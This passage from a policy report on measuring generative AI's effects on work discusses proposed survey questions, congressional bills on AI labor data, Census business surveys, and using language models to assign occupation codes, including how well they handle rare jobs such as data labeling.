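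The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding questions to the much larger Current Population Survey. Every month, interviewers would ask whether people had used generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provided it. Because the same people also report their jobs, hours and some of their earnings, researchers could compare AI users with others directly. A longer yearly set of questions would cover time saved and changes in team size. The draft list of tasks includes coding, writing and customer support but not reviewing AI's work, so the questions would have the same weakness on supervision. Adding reviewing as an answer choice would fix much of this.

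Congress has shown interest but mostly hasn't required anything. The Department of Labor's 2026 funding law only "encourages" the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effect on jobs, according to the wording quoted by the Office of Senator Young. In March, Government Executive (2026) reported that nine senators from both parties had signed a letter asking the Department, the Bureau and the Census Bureau to add AI questions to existing surveys.

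Two bills go further, though neither would create an occupation code. The AI DATA Act would authorize JOLTS and the time-use survey in law and make sure they collect data useful for studying AI (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly introduced it with Jim Banks and Todd Young on June 10 as *S. 4742* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and it went to the committee on health, education and labor. The House Education and Workforce Committee's June draft of the *AWARE Act* (2026) would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics report on the use of AI, and it suggests this may require surveys of both employers and workers.

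The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey periodically measures how many firms use AI, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). The Bureau is also updating that survey and its more frequent Business Trends and Outlook Survey to ask how AI changes firms' demand for workers and skills. Beech criticizes the existing questions because many need only a yes or no and researchers can't connect the answers to what happens to a firm's workers. For example, a bank with one AI tool and a bank that has rebuilt its loan department around AI can both answer yes.

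### Coding by language models

Language models could make revisions cheaper because much of the cost comes from assigning codes to millions of written answers. The Census Bureau's new program already codes about half of cases without a clerk, with an average error rate of about 6 percent. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that language models could also match payroll titles to SOC codes, which would reduce the work for employers who report occupations in wage records.

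A program that assigns occupation codes can have a low average error rate and still do much worse on rare jobs. Suppose a survey covers a million workers and 1,250 of them label data, about the share that Oxford Economics' estimate implies. The program finds 94 percent of the labelers, or 1,175. It also wrongly gives the same code to one in a thousand other workers, or about 1,000 people, such as corporate trainers who wrote "AI trainer". The program would report nearly 2,200 labelers, and almost half of them would do something else. The agency would need clerks to check everyone the program put in the new code, though the number is manageable in this example.

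Meisenbacher and colleagues report that smaller models trained specifically to match job advertisements to O*NET are generally more accurate than general-purpose language models. But a specialized model needs labeled examples, and a new occupation has none. The Census Bureau's program could not assign a code introduced in 2028 until clerks had labeled enough cases. A general-purpose model can work from a written definition on the first day, though probably with more mistakes. An agency could use one to suggest codes, have clerks confirm them, and train the specialized model on the results.

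Clerks and programs could also apply a new code to old answers. The Census Bureau could search the written answers from 2022 onward for people who described data labeling and estimate their number each year. It would need to recode only the answers in the few codes where labelers probably ended up. This would repair much of the break in the series, the main objection to adding codes more often. This method would work for household surveys but not for the employer survey, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have the same trouble with old answers as it had with data scientists.
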